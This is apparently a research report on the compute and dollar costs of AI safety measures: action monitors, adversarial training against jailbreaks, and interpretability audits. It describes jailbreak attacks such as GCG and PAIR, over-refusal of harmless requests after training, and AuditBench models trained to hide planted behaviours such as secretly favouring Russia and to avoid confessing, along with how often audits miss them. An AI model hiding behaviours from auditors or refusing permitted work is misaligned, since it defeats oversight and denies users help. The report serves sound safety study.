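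Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* puts the average price of a more thorough review of finished work at $15 to $25 for each proposed change to a program, depending on the size of the change. The service looks for bugs, not misbehaviour by the agent, but a search for hidden sabotage would presumably require similarly close reading. At $250 an hour, $20 pays for about five minutes of an engineer's time.

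### How long the agent waits

*SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of delay per action. Its reviewer, a fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters, decides whether to execute an action, ask the user or refuse. Over 277 steps, the agent, GPT-5.5, took 3.75 seconds per step, and the reviewer added 1.57 seconds, or 42%. A session of 50 steps would take about 80 seconds longer.

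Safety Sentry probably spends most of the 1.57 seconds generating text. It wrote 78 tokens per review on average, including its reasons and any question for the user. Llama Guard 3, an older safety classifier with twice as many parameters, wrote three tokens on the same chip and took 0.15 seconds, or 4% of the agent's time. Safety Sentry also reaches its decision before it finishes writing, so a developer could let approved actions go ahead sooner. The 42% also depends on the hardware. The reviewer ran on a single A40, a chip from 2020, and a faster chip would shorten the review without speeding up the agent.

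The small reviewer judged actions correctly 91% of the time on the main test, compared with 73% for Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the large models without special training. But the reviewer had learned from examples labelled in the same way as the test. On an email service absent from its training, its lead shrank to four percentage points (85% to 81%).

Waiting for the user to answer questions can take longer than the review itself. Chen and colleagues found that Safety Sentry needlessly questioned the user on 5% of harmless actions on the main test and 16% on the email service. In a session of 50 harmless steps, that means two or three unnecessary questions at the lower rate and eight at the higher one. If the user takes 30 seconds to answer each one, eight questions add four minutes, three times the delay from the reviewer's computation. The delay is much longer if the user is away.

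A check adds less delay when it can run alongside the main model. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) tested this with checks on whether a model follows the right instructions when they conflict, such as when a user's request conflicts with the developer's rules. Gemma 4 31B reviewed its own work with two checks. An input check looked for conflicts in the conversation while the model wrote its answer, and an output check read the completed answer.

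| | Median time | Increase | Slowest 5% took at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 46.8 s | – | 116.5 s |
| Parallel input check | 54.8 s | 17% | 125.9 s |
| Sequential output check | 69.4 s | 48% | 154.5 s |

If the check runs after the answer, the user waits for both. Running them in parallel makes the user wait only for the slower one, so in principle a check that takes less time than the answer adds no delay, though it still requires the same computation. The added 17% probably arose because both tasks shared the same eight chips, which were handling 96 requests at once.

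Those times cover only requests without a conflict. When the input check finds a conflict, the system discards the unfinished answer, adds a warning and starts again. False alarms therefore add delay, and their frequency varied widely between models. Gemma gave an unnecessary warning on one of 541 harmless requests that tested rule-following, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on 66, or 12%. If each restart doubled the time for an answer, Claude's false alarms would add another 12% to the average response time.

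A reviewer can't check an agent's action until the agent proposes it. The agent can keep working during the review only if the developer can undo the action, which is possible for an edited file but not for a sent email. Commands and messages that leave the system therefore need review before they are carried out, but reading or editing files mostly does not. Anthropic divided actions in roughly this way.

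The sequential output check is slower than the parallel input check but was not always safer. It reduced violations the most on ordinary conflicts over rules, by 81–99% across three models. Against an attacker that adapted to GPT-5.3's answers, however, Kariyappa and Suh found that it cut successful attacks by only 30%, while the input check cut them by 45%.

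## Adversarial training of language models

In adversarial training, developers generate attacks against a model during training and teach it to withstand them. The extra computing is a fixed cost because the finished model costs no more to run than before, whereas a monitor adds a cost for every token served. However, adversarial training can also make a model refuse harmless requests or write worse answers, which affects users for as long as the model is in service.

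### The objective and the loop

Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst version of each input:

min over θ of E[ max over x′ in N(x) of L(θ; x′, y) ]

x is an input, y is the answer the developer wants, θ is the model's weights, and L is the loss, which is high when the model answers badly. N(x) is the set of altered inputs that the developer lets the attacker use, and E is the average over the training data. The inner step, which ordinary training lacks, searches for the altered input x′ on which the current model does worst. The outer step then changes the weights to reduce the loss on x′.

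Nobody can find the true worst case for a language model, so developers run a limited search. They take a batch of harmful requests and alter each one until the model is more likely to comply. They then update the weights to make a refusal of the altered request more likely and the harmful answer less likely, and repeat the process on the updated model. A model that refuses everything would meet both goals, so most methods also train on ordinary conversations.

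Developers have to keep generating new attacks as the model changes during training. In *MIXAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) instead tried generating all the attacks once, against the original model. The share of harmful requests on which at least one test attack succeeded rose from 12.5% to 25% for Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model, and from 25% to 52.5% for Meta's Llama 3 8B.

### Text, embeddings and activations

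Adversarial training methods differ in what the search for attacks may alter. A search over real tokens finds prompts that an attacker could type, though it is slow. A gradient shows how a tiny change to the input would affect the loss, but a token cannot change by a tiny amount, so the search has to run the model on many candidate replacements.

A model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. In continuous adversarial training, the search for an attack shifts these numbers directly, within a fixed distance, and can follow the gradient at every step. The shifted embeddings usually don't correspond to any text, so the developer relies on the protection carrying over to real prompts. Latent adversarial training applies the same method to the activations at a layer inside the model.

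### Why the search multiplies the cost

Each step of a search over embeddings runs the model forward, at 2N FLOPs per token for a model with N parameters, and then backward. The backward pass takes 2N instead of the usual 4N, because the weights stay fixed during the search and need no gradients of their own. A search step therefore takes 4N and an ordinary training step 6N. With K search steps before each update, the total is

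4KN + 6N, which is 1 + 2K/3 times an ordinary training step.

Ten search steps multiply the computation by 7.7. With LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, an ordinary step takes only about 4N, so K search steps multiply the computation by 1 + K, or 11 when K is 10.

Only the attacked examples require this extra computation. If one example in eight is a harmful request and the rest are ordinary conversations, ten search steps with LoRA multiply the computation for the batch by 1 + 10/8, or 2.25, assuming all examples are equally long.

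### R2D2 and the first continuous methods

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues published R2D2 in 2024. It is an early method that searches over text using GCG, an attack that looks for strings of odd characters. Later that year, *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) compared R2D2 with CAT and CAPO, two methods that search over embeddings. CAT includes ordinary conversations in its training data. CAPO omits them and penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour.

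| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes through the model to attack one example | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
| Training examples (batch size × updates) | 512,000 | 49,920 | 23,040 |
| Passes in the whole run | 165.6 million | 0.23 million | 0.55 million |

R2D2 took 128.5 times as many passes as the continuous methods to attack one example. Its full training run took 299 times as many passes as CAPO's and, by the same table, about 708 times as many as CAT's.

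R2D2 used 299 times as many passes as CAPO, largely because it trained on 22 times as many examples, which has nothing to do with searching over text. It also used 13.5 times as many passes per example, averaging about 324 to CAPO's 24. Without reusing old attacks between updates, R2D2 would have averaged 2,570.

The difference in money was smaller still, at about tenfold. Dékány and colleagues put the cost of R2D2 at $192, for 16 hours on eight A100 chips, and the cost of their own run of CAT at $20, for 6 hours 40 minutes on two. They took R2D2's cost from its developers, so the two runs used different code.

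The timings for CAT also disagree. Xhonneux and colleagues measured 3.2 seconds per batch on one A100, which would put the whole run at 42 minutes. The later run took 13 GPU-hours, about 19 times as long. Perhaps the 3.2 seconds covered only part of an update, but neither paper confirms this. The 128.5 figure is a sound count of the work in one attack but a poor guide to the GPU time a full run takes.

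In one test, Xhonneux and colleagues also cut CAPO's search from ten steps to one. Robustness was similar, but the trade-off between robustness and capability was slightly worse. By the LoRA formula, the shorter search reduces the compute for an attacked example from 11 times to twice that of an ordinary training step.

### MixAT

MixAT combines an attack on text with a search over embeddings. For less than $1 per run, another language model paraphrases the harmful requests. The search then shifts the embeddings, starting from the paraphrases in about half of the batches and from the original requests in the rest.

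The table shows results for the smallest and largest models that Dékány and colleagues trained. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. The harmless requests are the 250 in XSTest that resemble harmful ones. The last column gives the share of 40 harmful requests for which at least one of several attacks worked.

| Model and method | Chips and hours | Cost | MMLU | Harmless requests answered | Harmful requests broken |
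|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | – | – | 56.2% | 98.8% | 100% |
| R2D2 | 8 A100, 16 h | $192 | 56.1% | 33.6% | 77.5% |
| CAT | 2 A100, 6 h 40 | $20 | 54.5% | 50.0% | 67.5% |
| Paraphrases only | 2 A100, 2 h 50 | $8.90 | 56.4% | 94.0% | 77.5% |
| MixAT | 2 A100, 4 h | $11.20 | 55.8% | 74.0% | 15.0% |
| MixAT with GCG | 1 H200, 16 h | $80.20 | 55.9% | 56.4% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, original | – | – | 81.1% | 98.8% | 100% |
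| CAT | 2 H200, 11 h 20 | $113.30 | 79.7% | 42.0% | 82.5% |
| Paraphrases only | 2 H200, 3 h | $30.40 | 80.8% | 92.0% | 100% |
| MixAT | 2 H200, 5 h 15 | $52.70 | 80.7% | 47.2% | 7.5% |

Training on paraphrases alone involves no search over embeddings, so it is the closest of these methods to ordinary fine-tuning. MixAT took 20% to 75% more GPU-hours than paraphrase-only training across the four models. An attacked example takes eleven times as much compute as an ordinary one, but the overall increase is far smaller, presumably because ordinary conversations fill much of each batch.

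Latent adversarial training was cheaper than MixAT on all three models for which Dékány and colleagues list both costs, although they write that MixAT has the lowest training costs of all the methods. On Qwen2.5-14B, latent adversarial training cost $11.30 and MixAT cost $30.20. MixAT was cheaper than CAT because it ran for 300 updates instead of 760, but each of its updates took 17% to 71% longer.

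The version with GCG allows a cleaner comparison between text and embeddings than R2D2 does, because the code and chip are the same. Applying GCG to only 10% of the examples raised training time on one H200 from about two hours to 16. It also cut the share of requests that at least one attack could break from 15% to 7.5%.

These dollar figures depend on the hardware. The same MixAT run on Llama 3 8B cost $21.90 on three A100s but $8.30 on one H200, at implied rates of about $1.50 an hour for an A100 and $5 for an H200. The run on the 32-billion-parameter model took 10.5 GPU-hours, about 1.4% of the 775 that preference optimisation took for Olmo 3 Instruct, a model of the same size. At the $2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, the run would cost $21.

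Testing costs far more than training. Running GCG against all 240 requests in the benchmark would have taken six days on one A100 for each model. At $1.50 an hour, that is $216 per model, or 19 times the cost of the Zephyr training run, so the GCG tests cover only 40 requests.

### Shortcuts for latent training

He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, looked for ways to make latent adversarial training more efficient. They worked on classifiers built from language models that sort film reviews or detect spam. Classifiers don't write answers, so the study provides no evidence about excessive refusals by chat models.

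With eight search steps, the search takes about two-thirds of the computation. This is less than the 84% given by the formula above, for two reasons. The backward pass of the search can stop at the attacked layer, and the update also trains on an unaltered copy of each example, which brings the update's computation to 14N. If the attacked layer is a quarter of the way up the model, each search step takes 2N + 1.5N = 3.5N, so eight steps take 28N and the total, including the update, is 42N.

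He and colleagues reduced the computation needed for both the search for attacks and the model update. They searched for attacks on a copy of the model with a quarter of the neurons removed from its feed-forward blocks, which hold about two-thirds of the parameters, and then applied those attacks to the full model. For the update, they froze the model and trained a correction to its activations that had at most 0.02% as many parameters as the model.

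| Model | FLOPs per step, standard (trillions) | With shortcuts | Saving | GCG success, standard | With shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 167.0 | 139.8 | 16% | 2% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 66.4 | 39.2 | 41% | 10% | 26% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 28.6 | 19.6 | 31% | 14% | 33% |

The published saving of 29.6% is the average of these three, and the largest model saved the least. GCG succeeded at least twice as often against every model, so the abstract's phrase "a moderate cost in robustness" is generous. Removing more neurons reduced robustness much further. GCG succeeded against Pythia-1.4B 89% of the time when the copy lacked half the neurons.

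On Qwen2.5-3B, a 41% cut in FLOPs shortened each training step by only 12.7%. Memory use fell by 74%, which could matter more to a small developer, who may need fewer chips as a result.

The study also gives a second comparison with R2D2, on an 8-billion-parameter model. An ordinary training step on 512 tokens takes about 25 trillion FLOPs by the 6N rule. Standard latent training takes about 7 times as much compute, and R2D2, at 3,750 trillion FLOPs, takes about 150 times as much. R2D2 therefore uses 22 times as much compute as latent training, compared with only five to six times as much on the two smaller models. The amount of text search a developer runs seems to affect compute as much as the choice to search over text.

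### Good scores from models that refuse too much

Most of these methods do little damage to MMLU scores, but MMLU doesn't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests. On Qwen2.5-32B, MixAT lowered the MMLU score by only 0.4 points but reduced the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model answered from 98.8% to 47.2%. R2D2 left Zephyr's MMLU score almost unchanged, but the model then refused two-thirds of the harmless XSTest requests.

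Xhonneux and colleagues explain how a model can learn to refuse in conversations and still do well on benchmarks. Testers normally give MMLU questions to a model without the chat template, the formatting that marks a text as a conversation with a user, so refusals learned in conversations may not show up. ARC, a set of school science questions, can't detect refusals at all, because testers only compare the probabilities that the model gives to the listed answers.

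The R2D2 version of Zephyr refused "Tell me a story" but told one when the user asked with "Could you please". It also explained how to build a bomb when asked with the same wording. It had apparently learned to refuse commands phrased like its training data, which made it less useful and less safe than its scores indicated.

XSTest requests are designed to look suspicious, so models would refuse ordinary requests much less often. MixAT models answered between 85% and 97.5% of 40 plainly harmless questions phrased like the harmful ones. XSTest results also vary by chance between training runs. Dékány and colleagues trained Zephyr with three random seeds, and it answered 88%, 74% and 63% of the harmless requests, although its average on multiple-choice tests stayed within 0.6 points.

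The quality of longer answers also fell. On MT-Bench, where another model grades replies in a conversation, Qwen2.5-32B dropped from 85.4 to 70.3 after training with MixAT. Training with paraphrases alone lowered the score to 71.6, so most of the loss probably comes from the fine-tuning recipe rather than the search.

After adversarial training, a model can also score well on one capability test and very poorly on another. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) tested a released version of Llama 3 8B trained with latent adversarial training. It scored 67% on MMLU but only 15% on BBH, a set of harder reasoning tasks. Two other defended versions of the same model scored 67% and 68% on BBH. The model may just have stopped answering in the expected format, but a user would notice that too.

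### Giving more weight to the worst cases

Most of these methods average the loss over the attacks in a batch, so a few attacks that still work can disappear among many that fail. WARDEN, from Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, replaces the average with

t × log( average of exp(Lᵢ / t) ),

where Lᵢ is the loss on attack i and t controls how sharply training concentrates on the worst ones. (The full objective has one more term, which helps to set t.) Suppose four attacks have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5. Their average is 2, and each counts for a quarter of it. With t = 1, the formula gives 3.7, and the attack with a loss of 5 receives 95% of the weight.

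This should add almost no computation, since training already computes the losses. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues say their method takes a comparable amount of computation to the methods it builds on, which is plausible, but they don't report how long any single run takes. A developer would also need more runs to tune the new settings for each model.

The refusals are easier to check. The table compares two base methods, CAT and CAPO, with their WARDEN versions on three models.

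| Model and base method | Average attack success | MMLU | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, CAT | 6.3% → 0% | 64.2% → 63.6% | 100% → 65% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.6% → 12.1% | 58.2% → 56.5% | 97.5% → 47.5% |
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 44.1% → 20.6% | 51.5% → 52.4% | 97.5% → 95% |

On Mistral-7B, WARDEN halved the attack success rate with little downside. The Llama model resisted every attack tested, and its MMLU score barely fell, but it refused 14 of 40 harmless questions. The paper presents this as the main exception, but Zephyr refused more than half.

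The low success rates also depend on which attacks are tested and how the results are combined. For CAT on Llama 3 8B, the WARDEN paper gives an average of 6.3% over four types of attack, but the most successful of these, GCG, worked 22.5% of the time. Dékány and colleagues found that at least one of their attacks worked on 82.5% of requests against the same kind of model. They included attacks that reword the request, such as PAIR, which alone succeeded 70% of the time. The WARDEN tests leave out attacks of this type.

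### Training an attacker alongside the model

Paulus and colleagues' AdvGame method trains a second language model as the attacker. For each request, the attacker writes two disguised versions and the defender answers each one twice. A judge model checks that the disguises keep the original meaning, then picks the better answer to each and the more effective disguise. The attacker and defender both learn from these choices.

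The attacker also rewords harmless requests to make the defender wrongly refuse them. This trains the defender against refusing too much, the main fault of the cheaper methods.

AdvGame requires six pieces of generated text and up to five judgements per request, while preference training on a fixed dataset needs neither. When the defender was Llama 3.1 8B, the judge had 70 billion parameters, almost nine times as many. Each run used 16 H200 chips for up to 48 hours. That is up to 768 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1,500 at $2 per GPU-hour. MixAT needed 1.7 GPU-hours for a model of the same size. Preference optimisation for Olmo 3 Instruct, a model four times as large, took about as many GPU-hours as the longest AdvGame run.

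| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 69.3% → 69.1% | 71.8% → 71.8% |
| PAIR attacks that succeeded | 42.5% → 9.1% | 45.0% → 7.2% |
| Harmless XSTest requests answered | 84.4% → 88.0% | 82.4% → 81.2% |
| Harmless requests styled as jailbreaks answered | 98.8% → 69.9% | 100% → 94.4% |

Llama handled harmless requests containing alarming words slightly better than before on XSTest, but it refused almost a third of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak, which use the elaborate framing typical of jailbreaks. Paulus and colleagues attribute these refusals to the Llama attacker, which was too weak to produce many convincing examples of this kind, and suggest adding such examples to the training data. A developer who ran only MMLU and XSTest would have missed these refusals.

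Part of the expense goes into training an attacker that the developer could reuse for red-teaming. It got past the original Qwen model on 56% of harmful requests within ten tries, slightly more often than PAIR or a similar automated attack. Training the attacker helped the defender less consistently. When Paulus and colleagues stopped the attacker from improving, the success rate of harmful WildJailbreak prompts against Qwen rose from 8.5% to 16.6%, but the rate on another benchmark hardly changed (4.7% to 5.1%).

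### How far these costs can be trusted

The chip-hours for single runs are fairly reliable, since anyone with a few GPUs can repeat them. The robustness measurements are less reliable. MixAT's 15% failure rate on Zephyr is six failures on 40 harmful requests, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 29%. Chance can even reverse a comparison. Xhonneux and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded 40% of the time against R2D2 and 10% against CAT, while Dékány and colleagues, using the same base model, got 7.5% against R2D2 and 42.5% against CAT. When they repeated PAIR against one CAT model, it succeeded 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of the time.

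A cheap rerun of a method may also produce a weaker model than the one behind the method's good results. At least one attack succeeded on 40% of requests to the released version of Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training. Dékány and colleagues could not reproduce that version with the public code, and the figure for their best attempt was 67.5%. The $7.10 they list for latent adversarial training on Llama 3 8B is presumably the cost of their own weaker version.

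Some published totals cover whole projects, including several models, failed settings and the attacks used for testing. Xhonneux and colleagues used at least 1,904 GPU-hours, and Zhang, Birrell and colleagues used at least 1,162. The first total is about 140 times the 13 GPU-hours of one CAT run, so it greatly overstates the compute needed for adversarial training. It is a better guide to the compute needed to develop a method, which would cost about $3,800 before salaries at $2 per GPU-hour.

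None of the five papers gives a cost for a frontier model. The largest model trained in any of them has 32 billion parameters, and Xhonneux and colleagues say they lacked the compute to train one with 70 billion. If GPU-hours grew in proportion to model size, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 330 GPU-hours ($660) for MixAT and up to 96,000 ($192,000) for AdvGame. A frontier developer would probably spend more, because it would have to cover more kinds of attack, repeat the training for each new version and run far larger tests.

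The drop in harmless requests answered is harder to predict at that scale. Models trained with MixAT answered 74% of XSTest's harmless requests at 7 billion parameters, 40% at both 8 and 14 billion, and 47% at 32 billion, so the larger models also failed to answer many of them.

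## Interpretability audits: Gemma Scope and AuditBench

Adversarial training tries to remove bad behaviour from a model, and an alignment audit looks for any that training has left in place or hidden. An interpretability audit does this partly by examining the model's activations. Audits take place mostly before release, so they add nothing to the cost of each token served. The costs are building the tools, most of which fit only one model, and having people or AI agents use them to investigate the model, and the two differ greatly in size. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope project gives the best figures on the cost of building tools, and AuditBench, a set of models with planted bad behaviours, gives the best evidence on what a short investigation can find.

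### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A single activation usually responds to many unrelated concepts, so reading activations one at a time tells an auditor little. A linear probe can find a concept, but only one that the developer has chosen in advance and collected examples of. A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples. It rewrites the n activations at one point in the model as a mixture of M features, where M is much larger than n but only a few features are active on any token:

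f = JumpReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the list of activations, f gives the strength of each feature, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each W is a table of n × M weights, and each b is a list of constants. JumpReLU keeps a feature's value if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training reduces

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀,

where the first term is the squared error of the reconstruction and the second counts the active features. A higher λ gives a shorter description of the activations but a less accurate one.

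Researchers work out what a feature means by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. One feature in Gemma Scope responds to idioms. The approach can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for, which is the main reason to use it in an audit.

A transcoder has the same parts but imitates a step of the model's computation. Its input x is what goes into one of the model's feed-forward blocks, and it learns to predict the block's output y, so the error to reduce becomes ‖y − ŷ‖², where

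ŷ = W_dec f + b_dec.

A skip transcoder adds a term, W_skip x, to capture the linear part of the block's computation. If a researcher holds the model's attention pattern fixed, the direct connections between features in two transcoders become linear, so she can measure how much each earlier feature contributed to a later one.

Reading a sparse autoencoder's features takes much more computation than reading a probe's score. For a model of width n and an autoencoder with M features, the encoder uses about 2nM FLOPs per token, while a probe on one layer uses 2n. Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters, has a width of 3,584, so the encoder of an autoencoder with 131,072 features uses 0.94 billion FLOPs per token, about 5% of what the model itself uses. This extra computation would matter if a company read the features on all its traffic, but an auditor reads them only on chosen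 prompts.

### What Gemma Scope cost to build

In July 2024, Google released Gemma Scope, a set of tools for Gemma 2, then its latest family of open models. The technical paper, *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), reports that creating the tools took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. The public announcement, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), gives the figure as about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B.

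The two shares give nearly the same amount of compute. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or 3.1 × 10²³ FLOPs, and 20% of that is 6.3 × 10²². Google trained Gemma 2 9B on 8 trillion tokens, so the 6N rule gives 6 × 9 billion × 8 trillion = 4.3 × 10²³ FLOPs, and 15% of that is 6.5 × 10²². On H100 chips running at the speed assumed earlier, 6.3 × 10²² FLOPs would take about 44,000 GPU-hours and cost $88,000.

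The 15% figure overstates how much computation Gemma Scope used relative to the models it covers. Gemma 2 9B learned partly by imitating a larger model's predictions, and Google's baseline excludes the computation used to produce them. If the larger model had 27 billion parameters, producing them would have taken 2 × 27 billion × 8 trillion FLOPs, as much as the training itself, and including that would lower the share to about 7.5%. Gemma Scope also covers a 2-billion-parameter model and three layers of a 27-billion-parameter model. It used only about 2.5% as much computation as pretraining all three models.

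Most of the expense comes from the number of autoencoders needed to cover whole models. Lieberum and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders at three points in every layer of the two smaller models, which made more than 400 for the main release. They trained most of these at several levels of sparsity, for a total of over 2,000. Each therefore cost about $44 on average.

Gemma Scope reports timings that support a figure of this size. One sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features processed 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, so the full 8 billion tokens would take about a day. By the 6N rule, the same training takes 4.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, which would take 31 hours on one H100 and cost about $63.

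An outsider paying public cloud prices could spend more on storage than on training. Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 pebibytes (22.5 million gigabytes) of activations to disk, which would cost $450,000 a month at a typical public price of $20 per terabyte per month. At these prices, storing activations also costs more than running the model again to regenerate them. Running Gemma 2 9B over 8 billion tokens takes about 100 GPU-hours, or $200, while storing the activations from just one point in the model for ten days costs about $730. Lieberum and colleagues calculated the opposite, that storing activations for 10 to 100 days usually costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them.

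Google presumably pays far less than public prices for its own disks, and its 32-bit calculations would have slowed the model down. Storing the activations also let the team retrain tools whenever it wanted. A developer that rents hardware and already knows which settings it wants would probably do better to generate activations as needed, which Lieberum and colleagues also recommend when disk space is short.

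The 20% doesn't include describing the features, which a person or model has to do for each one an auditor might need. Gemma Scope has more than 30 million features, many of them overlapping. Labeling them all automatically would cost about $30,000 if each label cost a tenth of a cent, which is a guess. Staff time was probably the largest cost. If the paper's ten authors spent an average of two months each on the project, their time cost about $830,000 at the $500,000 per person per year assumed earlier.

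### Gemma Scope 2 and tools that span layers

Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The team stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the original Gemma Scope, and trained more than a trillion parameters (Google DeepMind, *Gemma Scope 2*, 2025). Neither the announcement nor the main text of the technical paper gives the total computation used.

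By the 6N rule, training a trillion parameters would take roughly 6 × 10¹² × 8 × 10⁹ = 4.8 × 10²² FLOPs, or 33,000 GPU-hours ($67,000), if each tool trained on 8 billion tokens, as most did in the first release. That is about 2% of the computation for pretraining Gemma 3 27B on its 14 trillion tokens. The true figure is probably higher. By the same arithmetic, the first release would have needed 1.3 trillion parameters to reach its published computation total, but Google reported only hundreds of billions. The published total may therefore include trial runs and other work.

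The new release also includes tools that read several layers at once. These are useful because a model can spread one concept over many layers, and a separate tool for each layer would find many copies of it. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and helps predict the output of that layer and all later ones. A transcoder for a model with L layers therefore needs a table of weights for each pair of input and output layers, or L(L + 1)/2 tables. That is 351 tables for 26 layers and 1,953 for 62, so a model with 2.4 times as many layers needs 5.6 times as many tables.

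Suppose a developer wants 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers and a width of 2,304. With a separate transcoder for each layer, every feature needs two sets of 2,304 weights, one to read and one to write. With a cross-layer transcoder, each feature needs one set to read and an average of 13.5 to write, for a total of 14.5. Training the cross-layer transcoder on a billion tokens would take about 280 GPU-hours and cost about $560, compared with 38 GPU-hours and $77 for the separate transcoders.

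The technical paper *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes ways to reduce the computation needed to train multi-layer tools. Only 50 to 150 features are active on a given token, so the team used code that skips the inactive ones. Computation then grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. The number of parameters still grows with the square of the number of layers, and the team had to split them across many devices. The team also initialized the multi-layer tools from finished single-layer ones, skipping features too similar to any already chosen from an earlier layer. Even so, they trained full cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models. For all five model sizes, they trained a tool that covers four layers and needs less computation.

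### A tool for one audit

Google built both releases for researchers with many different questions. An auditor with one question may need a single sparse autoencoder at one layer. Collecting the activations takes 2NT FLOPs, where N is the model's size and T is the number of tokens used, and pretraining took 6ND, where D is the number of pretraining tokens. The share is therefore

2NT / 6ND = T / 3D,

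which does not depend on the size of the model. With 8 billion tokens and a model pretrained on 8 trillion, it comes to 0.03%. Training the sparse autoencoder itself would raise the total to about 0.04% for Gemma 2 9B, or $260, compared with 15% for all of Gemma Scope.

Collecting the activations costs more for a larger model, but the tool itself adds proportionally less. A model with 70 billion active parameters would take about 780 GPU-hours, or $1,600, to process the same 8 billion tokens. An auditor would probably want to cover several layers and try a few settings, which could raise the cost to tens of thousands of dollars. Each new model would also need a new tool, or at least a retrained one. It is also hard to know when the tool is good enough. According to both Gemma Scope papers, researchers have no agreed measure of a sparse autoencoder's quality.

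### AuditBench

An auditor who finds nothing in a real model can't tell whether the model has no hidden problems or the audit missed them. Researchers therefore plant a known behaviour in a model, called a model organism, and see whether an auditor can find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) does this with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each has one of 14 behaviours, such as secretly favouring Russia's interests, inventing citations about AI safety, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers.

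The team planted each of the 14 behaviours with either example conversations that showed it or 40,000 invented documents that described it. It then trained the models not to confess, using either supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which showed them evasive answers to imitate, or KTO, which also penalised confessions. The combinations produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could write 25,000 tokens and then had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any of the ten was right. The agent could always chat with the model, and most sets added one more tool:

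- With text completion, the model continues a piece of raw text outside the chat format.
- User sampling makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own.
- Prefilling lets the agent write the opening words of the model's answer.
- Honesty steering shifts the model's activations in a direction associated with honest answers.

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
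| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The helper is another language model that writes varied prompts for the tool and returns all the results. The three best tools need no access to the model's activations. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model, and honesty steering made the agent much worse.

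At Haiku's price of $5 per million output tokens, a run's 25,000 tokens cost 12.5 cents. If the agent's steps resembled those of the coding agent in the earlier example, reading and rereading the conversation would bring the total to about 60 cents per run. All 11,648 runs would then have cost about $7,000, excluding the cost of running the audited models.

However, the tools weren't compared at equal compute. The 25,000-token budget excludes the tools' own output, so it doesn't count the extra work done by the helper models. Sheshadri and colleagues also developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models, which may make the tools that needed the most tuning look better than they are.

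The most important result for assurance is that the agent's success varied with how the model was trained. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained with documents and SFT, but only 22.2% of the time on models trained with conversations and KTO. On these harder models, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse. Text completion's advantage came almost entirely from the models trained on documents, where it succeeded more than 80% of the time. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour will presumably write more of them when asked to continue raw text.

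A clean result from such an audit is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a hidden behaviour of this kind. If the audit would find it 58% of the time and never raised a false alarm, finding nothing lowers the chance to 4.5%. At a detection rate of 22%, it lowers the chance only to 8%.

A real audit would also produce false alarms, because the agent has to make ten guesses even if the model has no hidden behaviour, and an auditor would have to check them all. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that suggests what this checking would cost. An AI agent edits a prompt in 5 to 15 ways, samples new answers each time and measures how often a behaviour appears, for $1 to $2 in fees per investigation. Checking ten guesses this way would cost $10 to $20,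 many times the cost of producing them.

### From a tool's output to the right answer

Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools which reveal relevant evidence often fail to help the agent, a problem they call the tool-to-agent gap. The agent often left good tools unused. For example, it didn't try text completion at all in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could prefill answers, it often chose opening words that the model being audited would probably have written anyway. The helper models did so well largely because the agent no longer had to make these choices.

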